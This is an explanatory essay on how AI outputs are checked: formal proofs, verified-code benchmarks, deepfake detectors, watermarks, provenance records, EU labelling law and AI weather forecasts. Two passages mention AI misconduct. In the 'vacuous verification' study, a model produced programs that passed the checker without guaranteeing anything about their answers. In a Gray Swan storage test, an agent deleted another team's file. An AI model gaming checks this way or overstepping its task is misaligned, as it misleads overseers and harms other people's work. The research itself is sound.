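In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. People read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere, and in doing so they find mistakes. The three concluded that formal proofs could never give programs the kind of reliability that mathematics has, because nobody does this with a long mechanical proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's release and call the 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem".

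Part of their case is that people have to trust definitions, which can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. Euler's formula from the 1750s says that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of arguing over proofs and counterexamples to work out which solids the formula applies to, and a checker given Euler's idea of a solid could not have worked this out for them.

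They also say that relying on Lean only shifts trust to a large body of software. Here they overstate the evidence. They attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to blind spots it shared with the kernel, but the postmortem describes two unrelated bugs. They also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but Lean had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before their paper appeared.

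DeMillo and Lipton's strongest argument is that even if the statement is right and the checker flawless, a proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information: verified or not verified. Mathematicians value proofs for the ideas in them, which they can reuse on other problems. DeMillo and Lipton consider a manuscript's usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. At one week per manuscript, a specialist would need about 14 years to read all 722. They suggest that AI companies choose one result, present it at an ordinary mathematics conference and send someone who can answer questions about it.

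DeMillo and Lipton are right that the proof doesn't tell anyone *why* the Riemann hypothesis is true, but knowing that it is true still helps mathematicians. Over more than a century, they proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", including a precise limit on how far the count of primes can stray from a standard formula. They can now drop the "if" without having read any of the proof's 17 million lines. Similarly, an engineer who needs to know whether a method always gives the right answer can use a machine-checked proof without reading it.

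Other writers accept part of the 1979 argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees that acceptance is social but argues that the 1979 paper was wrong about where the social process would end up. Mathematicians themselves have begun to demand machine checking. According to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the core of the argument survives, because only readers can make a result trustworthy in the 1979 paper's sense. It adds that the problem is now one of quantity, since the number of certified claims no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified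 but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say that he *knows* one of OpenAI's results until he had studied it and convinced himself.

A proof can be both machine-checked and understood by people. In early November 2026 an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones on certain problems. Lean has checked the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, reported that human experts had read and understood it. Those experts can explain the idea to students and judge whether it might work on a related problem. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as code with only a short explanatory note, which leaves readers with much more to work out. Both theorems are equally proved, but mathematicians could at first learn more from the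 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

### Proofs about programs

Proof checkers can also establish facts about software. This takes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and a proof that the program (the implementation) meets it for every permitted input. For a function that gives the number of days in a year, the specification could say that the answer is 366 if the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100, and 365 otherwise. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year could not be proved to meet this specification. But if the person writing the specification also believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the specification will contain the same mistake, and the checker will accept a valid proof that the faulty program meets it.

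Models have become much better at writing such programs. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark for what they call vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. It contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models they tested succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so these rates aren't directly comparable. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

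De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how, by early 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs had converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every input. Compression suits this approach because people can easily say what they want from it, which is that unpacking a packed file should return the original. But a program that leaves every file unchanged would also meet that requirement, although it compresses nothing.

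Success rates are far lower when the model also has to write the specification. VeriContest, a later benchmark in Rust, starts from a description in ordinary English and checks the specification, the program and the proof. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed 5.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 1.9%, with one attempt each. A system of seven cooperating agents based on the same Claude model reached 7.8%, although it had more chances to repair its work. Newer models would probably do better, but the difference from the vericoding results suggests that people did much of the hard part by supplying the specifications.

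### Verified against what?

The figures for Claude come from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which argues that "verified" covers three separate questions: whether the checker accepted the proof, whether the proved guarantee refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. A specification file might define a condition called MaxCorrect, but if none of the program's guarantees use it, the checker has nothing to prove about the answer. The checker will accept the program after confirming more basic things, such as that it always finishes, so the program passes on the first question and fails on the second.

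Now suppose that the guarantee does mention MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the answer be at least 0. Given the list [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0 instead of 7. The checker still accepts the certificate, which is a valid proof that the program meets the specification for every list, since the program always returns 0.

A better specification requires that the answer appear in the list and that no number in the list be larger. Either condition alone would allow a wrong answer, such as 3 under the first or 1,000 under the second. The specification should also require that the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no largest number. Conditions like these are easy to leave out, even for a task that a child understands.

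Vempaty and colleagues tested how often this matters by rebuilding an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of small programming problems.

| Problems | Programs the checker accepted | Accepted programs with any guarantee about the answer | Accepted programs with a guarantee that refers to the specification |
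|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The paper's headline compares 99.1% with 1.9%, but Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference to the specification does not show that a proof is empty. A program can state a meaningful guarantee directly, for example that the result is twice the input, without naming anything in a separate file. It can also refer to a named condition that is always true and so guarantees nothing. The middle column is therefore more informative. On HumanEval, 1,539 of the 1,625 accepted programs had no guarantee about their answers, so verification showed almost nothing about whether those answers were correct. Most of the programs were still right, since about 93% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests. The prompt had also shown the model an example without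 any guarantee, which the model largely copied.

Their own seven-agent system accepts only programs whose guarantees refer to the specification. Yet 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs on one benchmark failed hidden tests, and so did 229 of 1,545 on another. These failures could come from specifications that were too weak, or from errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. Someone would have to examine each failure to tell.

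One way to test a specification is to turn its guarantee into a small program and give it answers known to be right or wrong. For the maximum of [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject 0. The weak version of MaxCorrect accepts both, which reveals the fault without anyone reading a proof. The researchers ran this test and three others on 1,316 programs that were fully verified and had also passed the hidden tests. Only 41% passed all four. Many of the programs therefore seem to have been correct even though their specifications did not fully define correctness. These gaps are harmless until someone changes a program and relies on its old specification to catch mistakes.

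### What resists specification

Some properties that people care about are easy to state exactly. For example, a transfer between two bank accounts should leave their combined balance unchanged, a program should never read another program's memory, and a file should open only for users on a given list. An overseer who can read such a statement can approve code they could never follow, provided a checker has accepted a proof that the code satisfies it.

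Other properties depend on things outside the program. A hospital could prove that the software in a drug pump never exceeds the dose limit a nurse enters. No proof about the software can show that the nurse entered the right limit, or that the pump's motor delivers the amount the software specifies. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes a similar objection to program verification, made by the philosopher James Fetzer in 1988, that a proof concerns an abstract program while people depend on a physical machine.

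Usefulness is even harder to specify, because it depends on who is asking. A two-page summary of a contract may suit a manager but leave out the clause that a lawyer needs. A developer could require the summary to have fewer than 800 words and mention every party to the contract, and a model could meet both conditions without helping the manager or the lawyer. Harm depends on what people do with an output. The same explanation of how a lock works can help someone who has lost their keys and someone who is breaking in. A specification of harm would have to refer to the reader's intentions, which the program cannot observe.

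Developers can still prove narrower claims about a system whose overall behaviour nobody can specify. In Gray Swan's storage test, an agent deleted another team's file, and it could have done so while meeting an exact specification such as "frees at least 10 gigabytes". A checker could confirm that the software around the agent enforces an equally exact rule, "deletes only files on the approved list", but someone who knows what the other teams are working on would have to write the list.

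## How can generated images, video and audio be checked?

A proof checker needs only the proof, but people most often ask whether the event in a video happened, and the video may not contain the answer. Suppose a clip shows a mayor taking an envelope of cash. Any viewer can follow it about as well as an expert. But a generated clip could in principle match a recording exactly, so watching more closely may not reveal whether the mayor took the money or who made the file.

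How a file was made doesn't determine whether it misleads people. Someone can post a real video of a 2019 flood as today's news, and a broadcaster can generate an accurate animation of yesterday's train crash. Technical checks deal almost entirely with how a file was made, so people still need witnesses, bank records or footage from a second camera to find out what happened.

### How well people can tell

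*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The studies gave 34 estimates of accuracy, and only eight were clearly better than guessing: all three for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. The studies differed too much for Ramos to combine their results into one figure. Some were also tiny, including one with two raters, and may have been too small to show that people did better than guessing.

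People do best with voices, but not well enough to rely on. In one of the reviewed studies, Korean listeners classified 75% of voices correctly. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in *Warning*, where 529 people spotted 73% of faked speech and did only slightly better after hearing examples. Bank staff who did equally well would accept 27% of faked callers as real, and speech models have improved since then. Better synthetic speech also makes fake videos more convincing. In experiments with 2,215 people, faked political speeches were harder to recognise with a synthetic voice than with a voice actor (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*).

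How well people recognise AI-generated images depends heavily on which model made them. In another study from the review, people recognised 64% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. Someone who has learned to look for one model's mistakes may therefore do badly on images from another.

The review includes no video. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 people on 18 real clips and 18 generated ones. Six of the generated clips were made from written descriptions (text-to-video), six by animating still pictures (image-to-video) and six by extending existing footage beyond its frame (outpainting).

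| Type of clip | How often people called it AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 79% |
| Outpainting | 49% |
| Text-to-video | 43% |
| Real footage | 36% |

People called text-to-video clips AI-generated only slightly more often than they did real footage. The study reports a bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but by these figures people called them synthetic a little less than half the time. The study used only six clips of each generated kind, so a different selection could change the ranking.

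Fakes are probably harder to spot in everyday viewing than in these tests, because test participants know that some of the material is fake. In one small study in Ramos' review, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know. Practice may help, as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found with images, but few people scrolling through a news feed have had such training.

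### Detectors

A detector is a classifier that looks for traces of generation in a file, such as unusual noise in an image or odd timing in a voice. Developers train it on real and synthetic files, and it flags every file that scores above a threshold the user sets.

A detector can far outperform people. In *Is this real?*, people did little better than guessing at telling real pictures of faces from fakes, and tended to take the fakes for real, while a neural network classified both very accurately. However, the traces a detector relies on may be different in a newer generator's output, and ordinary editing or compression can blur them. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) consider detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and describe early results from one of OpenAI's detectors as fragile after some changes to the image. They built Google's watermark, so they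 are not neutral. They also point out that even when a detector correctly identifies an image as synthetic, it usually cannot tell which company's model made it.

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when synthetic files are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of synthetic files and 2% of real ones, and 1% of the files that reach a news agency are synthetic. Out of 10,000 files, 100 are synthetic, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 real files, so only 95 of its 293 alarms, about a third, are correct.

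If half the files were synthetic, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of real and synthetic files, so good results may be a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a news agency's daily work. When 1% of files are synthetic, nine in ten alarms will be correct only if the detector flags no more than about one real file in a thousand.

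An editor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the file is synthetic. If a second detector had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, a file that both flagged would be synthetic about 96% of the time. But detectors trained on similar files probably share many of their mistakes. People may give a better second opinion. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites research in which people and detectors made different errors, and groups of people did better when they could see a detector's prediction.

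### Watermarks

A developer can add a deliberate trace to generated media, so that checkers don't have to rely on accidental ones. Google's SynthID adds a watermark to a finished image. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, and a second, the decoder, can later find the pattern. The pattern also carries a code, 136 bits long in the version Google offers to other companies. The code could record, for example, which company's model made the image.

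Reading a watermark is a statistical test, because editing damages some of the hidden bits and an unmarked image matches some of them by luck. Suppose a watermark has 64 hidden bits. In an unmarked image, each bit that the decoder reads has an even chance of matching, so 32 match on average. The standard deviation is

√(64 × ½ × ½) = 4.

If 52 bits match, the result is (52 − 32) / 4 = 5 standard deviations above the average. Only about one unmarked image in 4.4 million would match this well, so this image almost certainly carries the mark.

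More checks produce more false matches. A platform that tested a billion unmarked images at this threshold would expect about 230. If the decoder had to try 1,000 possible codes on each image, about one unmarked image in 4,400 would match one of them. Heavy editing can also make the decoder miss a real mark. If only 40 bits of a marked image still match, the result is two standard deviations above the average for unmarked images. About 3% of unmarked images match at least that well, so the decoder cannot confirm the mark.

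In practice, hidden bits do not behave quite like fair coins, so Gowal and colleagues compare an image's score with those of many unmarked images. If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high, they estimate that an unmarked image would do so (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.05% of the time. They make a similar comparison with marked images, and the system can decline to answer when the result is unclear.

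Google tested the version of its watermark for other companies on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression, rotation, colour filters and added text. It set the threshold so that about 0.1% of unmarked images would exceed it. The decoder then found 99.98% of the marks after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest changes, while the best competing method found 91% and 83%. At these rates, if 1% of a news agency's files carried the mark, about 91% of the positive results would be correct, compared with a third of the detector's alarms. But Google ran these tests itself, and they covered ordinary handling of images more than deliberate attempts to defeat the mark.

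Designers want a watermark to be invisible, to survive editing and to carry a long code, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. An invisible mark also has to lie in details that people don't notice, so in principle someone could change those details and still have a picture that looks just as good. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they considered natural, a determined attacker can always remove a watermark without much loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues also call perfect security impossible, and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

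A forged mark could do as much harm as a missing one, because it could make a genuine video of a crime look generated. Google ties each mark to the content of its image so that people can't easily copy the mark to another image. Gowal and colleagues also describe keeping a database of fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of the images a model has generated. A forger would then need a picture that carried the right mark and matched one of the fingerprints. However, storing fingerprints is costly, and a larger database produces more accidental matches.

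Even a genuine mark shows only that someone used an AI tool. If a newspaper used one to brighten a real photograph, the photograph could carry the mark even though it shows something that happened.

The trade publication PPC Land reported that Google had used SynthID to mark more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. A year earlier, it had marked about 10 billion pieces of content. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use the company's detector, which also covers material from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and will soon cover Apple's.

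### Provenance records

A provenance record can hold much more information than a watermark can, such as the date, the tool used and a list of edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft.

A camera, editing program or AI service writes a record of what it did, such as generating or cropping the image. To tie this record to the file, it adds the file's hash, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one pixel. It then signs the record with a secret key. The signature usually identifies the company that provides the device or program, sometimes a news organisation, and seldom the person who used it. If someone later edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software signs a new record that refers to the old one.

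To check a file, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the signer's public certificate to confirm the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list. If someone has replaced the mayor's face without adding a new record, the hashes will differ and the check will fail.

A forger may find it easier to trick a device into signing than to break the signature. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for its cameras after a photographer showed that one model could sign a picture it had not taken. Revoking a certificate warns people about future fakes, but also casts doubt on every genuine photograph that relied on the certificate.

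The file stores the record separately from the picture, so a platform that re-saves an uploaded image can keep the whole picture and drop the record. Viewers then lose the signer's name, the date and the list of edits, and the file looks the same as one that never had a record. Gowal and colleagues note that this often happens by accident. OpenAI lists uploads, screenshots and format changes as causes, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

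A watermark may survive when the record is lost. Heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains that the identifier in the watermark can sometimes be used to restore the original record. OpenAI uses both watermarks and records for this reason. If OpenAI kept no copy of the record, the watermark would still show that an AI tool was involved, but not when someone made the image or how they edited it.

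Even an intact record shows only where a file came from, and the file can still mislead. A camera will sign a photograph of actors staging a riot. A genuine clip of the mayor can have a valid record and a false caption. If the envelope in the clip held concert tickets, the record would not show that.

### When no mark is found

A missing watermark or provenance record doesn't show whether a file is real or generated. The file may come from an old camera, a platform may have removed the record, or someone may have used a generator that doesn't mark its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026) points out that many image tools have little incentive to adopt these standards, and that OpenAI's measures don't cover images from those tools. Anyone who plans to deceive people can use a tool that hasn't adopted the standards.

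OpenAI's public checker gives no definite answer when it finds no signal. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that the checker works only on still images and audio, so it cannot yet check OpenAI's videos. Once most well-known companies mark their output, people may start to treat unmarked images as real, which would make unmarked fakes more convincing.

### What European law now requires

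Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to add machine-readable marks to generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of people, places or events, and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

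The marking duty therefore now covers both old and new systems. A provider that ignores it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the transparency rules also do not cover content that no reasonable viewer could take for real, such as a scene that defies the laws of physics.

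Companies can show that they comply with their legal duties by following a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, is not on the published list, but the law still applies to it if it offers its systems in the EU.

The code generally requires several layers of marking, because no single technique is enough, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, sets out the main commitments. Providers that sign will:

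- attach signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to what their systems generate;
- keep existing marks, as far as technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's material;
- forbid users to strip the marks on purpose;
- give the public a free way to check for them.

The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC thinks no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. People may now have to try each company's checker. By 2 February 2027, signatories must provide a common way to find the right checker. The Act calls for marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and IPTC thinks no current technique is all four.

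These rules will probably increase the number of marked files considerably, but they will have less effect on people who run a freely available model on their own computers and have no interest in complying. Viewers also can't learn anything from a machine-readable mark unless they or the platform check the file. The visible label on a deepfake is meant to inform viewers without that check, but it depends on the publisher's honesty, and the duty to label does not cover personal, non-professional use.

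### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

Rules on disclosing AI use in political ads are much looser in the United States. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos for the midterm elections made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns. A later total for the midterms was $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

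Disclosure became less common as the number of ads grew. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported that 48% of the first 33 ads the project tracked had a disclaimer. By September the project had found 164 ads, and 31% had a disclaimer. The ads without one accounted for 78% of the spending.

The true share without disclosure was probably even higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers followed press reports, searched for disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking. Searching for disclaimers favors ads that have them, and a convincing ad without one can easily go unnoticed. The project describes its count as an underestimate.

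Many of the unlabelled ads may have been legal, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 states with some law on AI-generated media in political advertising, and most of these laws require a label on deepfakes. The project would have counted an ad that used a generated handshake in place of stock footage, even though that ad would not have deceived anyone about a candidate.

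Other ads did invent a candidate's words. One for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, warned that such ads may influence voters even if they recognise that the ads use AI. If so, labels and watermarks would only partly solve the problem.

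Ridout also expects some voters to conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything. A politician could exploit this by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated. A signed record from the camera would be good evidence against that claim, if the camera made one and every platform that carried the recording kept it.

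## How can a generated simulation be checked?

People use a simulation, unlike a recording, to find out what would happen, so knowing who made it, or with which tool, helps little to check it. For example, an official deciding whether to evacuate a city needs to know whether the real hurricane will behave like the simulated one.

Older simulators use equations that people wrote. Traditional weather models, for example, solve equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, and use approximations for clouds. A critic can read these equations and approximations and object to any of them. A learned simulator is a model trained on data to predict or generate how a system or scene develops over time. Its rules are contained in millions of numbers adjusted during training, so a critic cannot simply read its assumptions about clouds.

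Some learned simulators predict real processes, such as the weather, the climate or the behaviour of a new material. Others generate interactive worlds, usually as video, in which developers train or test robots and self-driving cars. When a car's software turns the wheel, for example, the simulator generates what the car's cameras would show next.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a simulator by checking that it computes what its designers specified, and validate it by checking that its results match the real world.

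Suppose a program is meant to calculate how far a stone falls in t seconds, using the formula ½ × 9.8 × t² metres. After three seconds the answer should be 44.1 metres. If the code doesn't square the time, it returns 14.7, and verification catches the mistake. But if someone uses the correct program for a feather, the answer will be badly wrong, because the formula leaves out air resistance. An engineer who reads the formula can predict this error without an experiment.

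The developers of a learned simulator can verify that their software multiplies the right numbers and that training reduced the error it was meant to reduce. But the only specification for what the network should predict about next Tuesday's storm is what the weather turns out to be, so a proof checker would have little to check the prediction against. Nearly all the evidence has to come from validation, and developers cannot read the network to find out where it will fail, as the engineer could in the feather example.

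### Hurricane forecasts

Validation works well for weather forecasts because the outcome is known within days. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which was trained on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, and repeats this until the forecast covers 15 days. Each step includes some randomness, so repeated runs produce a range of possible storms.

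Evaluators compare a storm's predicted path with a reconstruction of its actual path, which specialists make afterwards from observations. They measure the distance between the predicted and actual centres and average it over many forecasts. They count only cases in which every model produced a forecast, since a model could otherwise improve its average by producing none for difficult storms. In 2023 and 2024, five-day forecasts from DeepMind's model were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based global system. The physics-based system was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so DeepMind's model gave about 30 hours' more warning.

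Some storms are easier to predict than others, so forecasters also compare a model with a "no-skill" forecast. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that this baseline uses only climatology (what past storms did) and persistence (what the storm is doing now). If the baseline were off by 460 km and a model by 230 km, the model's skill would be 1 − 230/460, or 50%.

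In the 2026 season up to September 6, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), by as much as 30% at five days ahead, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength only about as accurately as the official forecasts. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes a similar verdict from the NHC on the model's path forecasts in the eastern Pacific in 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana.

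The NHC's forecasters use DeepMind's model themselves, so the official forecast is not an independent human forecast to compare it with. They also deliberately give up some accuracy so that their forecasts change gradually, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a path that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path moved back and forth far more than the NHC's. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC's Dan Brown adds that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure, then decide which models to rely on.

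Combining models also helps. When Alet and colleagues added their model to a weighted average of the models forecasters already used, path forecasts improved by 28% on average and strength forecasts by 6%. The AI and physics-based models tend to make different mistakes, whereas two AI reviewers trained on similar code may make similar ones.

### What a good record supports

NHC forecasters can use DeepMind's model without knowing why it predicts that a storm will turn east, just as patients could use aspirin before anyone knew how it works. The forecasters have hundreds of scored forecasts, new results every few days and other models to compare it with. An explanation of the model's predictions would be useful when models disagree, but forecasters who ignored a more accurate model because they couldn't explain it would give people less warning.

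A developer can build a record for a new model from past events, without waiting for new ones. For each test year, Alet and colleagues trained their model only on data from earlier years and then had it forecast that year's storms.

There is much less data for checking forecasts of the worst storms. One study, described below, found only 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, worldwide between 2018 and 2023. If a model had forecast all 20 well, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 14% of such storms. Thousands of good forecasts of ordinary weather would lower that figure only if the model handles extreme storms in the same way.

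### Storms stronger than any in the data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data excluding every moment when a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 to 5 was active. For a third version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on those 20 Category 5 storms.

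Meteorologists can measure a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Pressure in the Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), while the training data for the version without strong storms contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa. That version's forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The other two versions forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength.

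The version trained without strong storms predicted global weather and storm paths as accurately as the fully trained one, so the usual scores would not have revealed its weakness. A test of physics would not have distinguished the two either. In a real tropical storm, the wind and the pressure differences around the centre balance in a known way, but both versions' forecasts violated that balance near the centre.

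Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from only one ocean region. FourCastNet then did much better on that region's Category 5 storms, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, found the same effect in a real forecast. In April 2024 the Dubai area had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Five days ahead, the AI model GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm. The researchers then trained it further on altered data, in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

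A model may therefore predict an event that is new to one place if its training data includes a similar event elsewhere, but fail on one that is new everywhere. Even a similar event in the training data doesn't guarantee success. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five other storms that brought around 90 to 100 mm, although its training data included a storm of the same type with 126 mm.

### A dispute about records

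*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in April 2026, reported that three AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. Each model gave a single forecast instead of a range. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that this made the test unfair.

Suppose a day's high has a 90% chance of being 38°C and a 10% chance of being 44°C, in a place where the record is 42°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 38.6°C. Whenever the record is broken, this forecast is 5.4 degrees too low, so even a perfect forecast of the average would do badly on a test that includes only record-breaking days.

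A fairer test asks for the probability of a record and scores every day, including those without one. One such score, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a record falls on one of ten such days, a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance each day scores 0.09 on average. One who always rules it out scores 0.10, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

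Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the leading physics-based system with four AI models that produce ranges of forecasts, using the heat, cold and wind records set in 2022. The AI models did better on heat and cold at almost every forecast length. Their advantage on wind shrank for larger records and longer forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same for heat and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations.

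These results weaken the general claim that AI cannot predict records, but they don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment. A record for one town in July may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so the models could have learned from hotter places, as GraphCast learned from rain outside Dubai. Repeating the FourCastNet experiment with a model that produces ranges would test the claim more directly.

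In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a general DeepMind weather model predicted paths better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Part of the reason may be that ERA5, the main dataset for training AI weather models, underestimates those winds too. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so it is not a pure record of what happened. Van Velthoven and colleagues reversed the ranking of some older models by changing only the reference data used to judge them.

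Some models generate extreme weather instead of forecasting it. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) left extreme rainstorms out of the training data for a generator called StormGen, which still produced storms more extreme than any it was trained on. However, the researchers had set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster would not know in advance that one was coming. An engineer designing a dam would also need to know how often such storms occur. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a model that generates a thousand weather sequences ending in the same disaster, such as Superstorm Sandy, and warns that some may not be physically realistic. Sandy happened once, so planners have only one real sequence to compare with the generated ones.

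### The climate decades ahead

Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 against the actual outcome in time to decide whether to rely on it. Researchers can test whether a model reproduces the past, but Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) found in *AIMIP Phase 1* that this is not enough. They gave AI models the sea surface temperatures from 1979 to 2024 and had them simulate the atmosphere. The models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional climate model did, although some underestimated the warming trend. But their predictions diverged when they were tested under conditions outside their training data. Similar scores on the past do not show which of these conflicting predictions, if any, is right.

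*WIND* (2026) describes how an AI weather model started in a warmer atmosphere tends to drift back towards the climate it was trained on. FourCastNet had a similar fault, as it weakened storms that were stronger than those in its training data.

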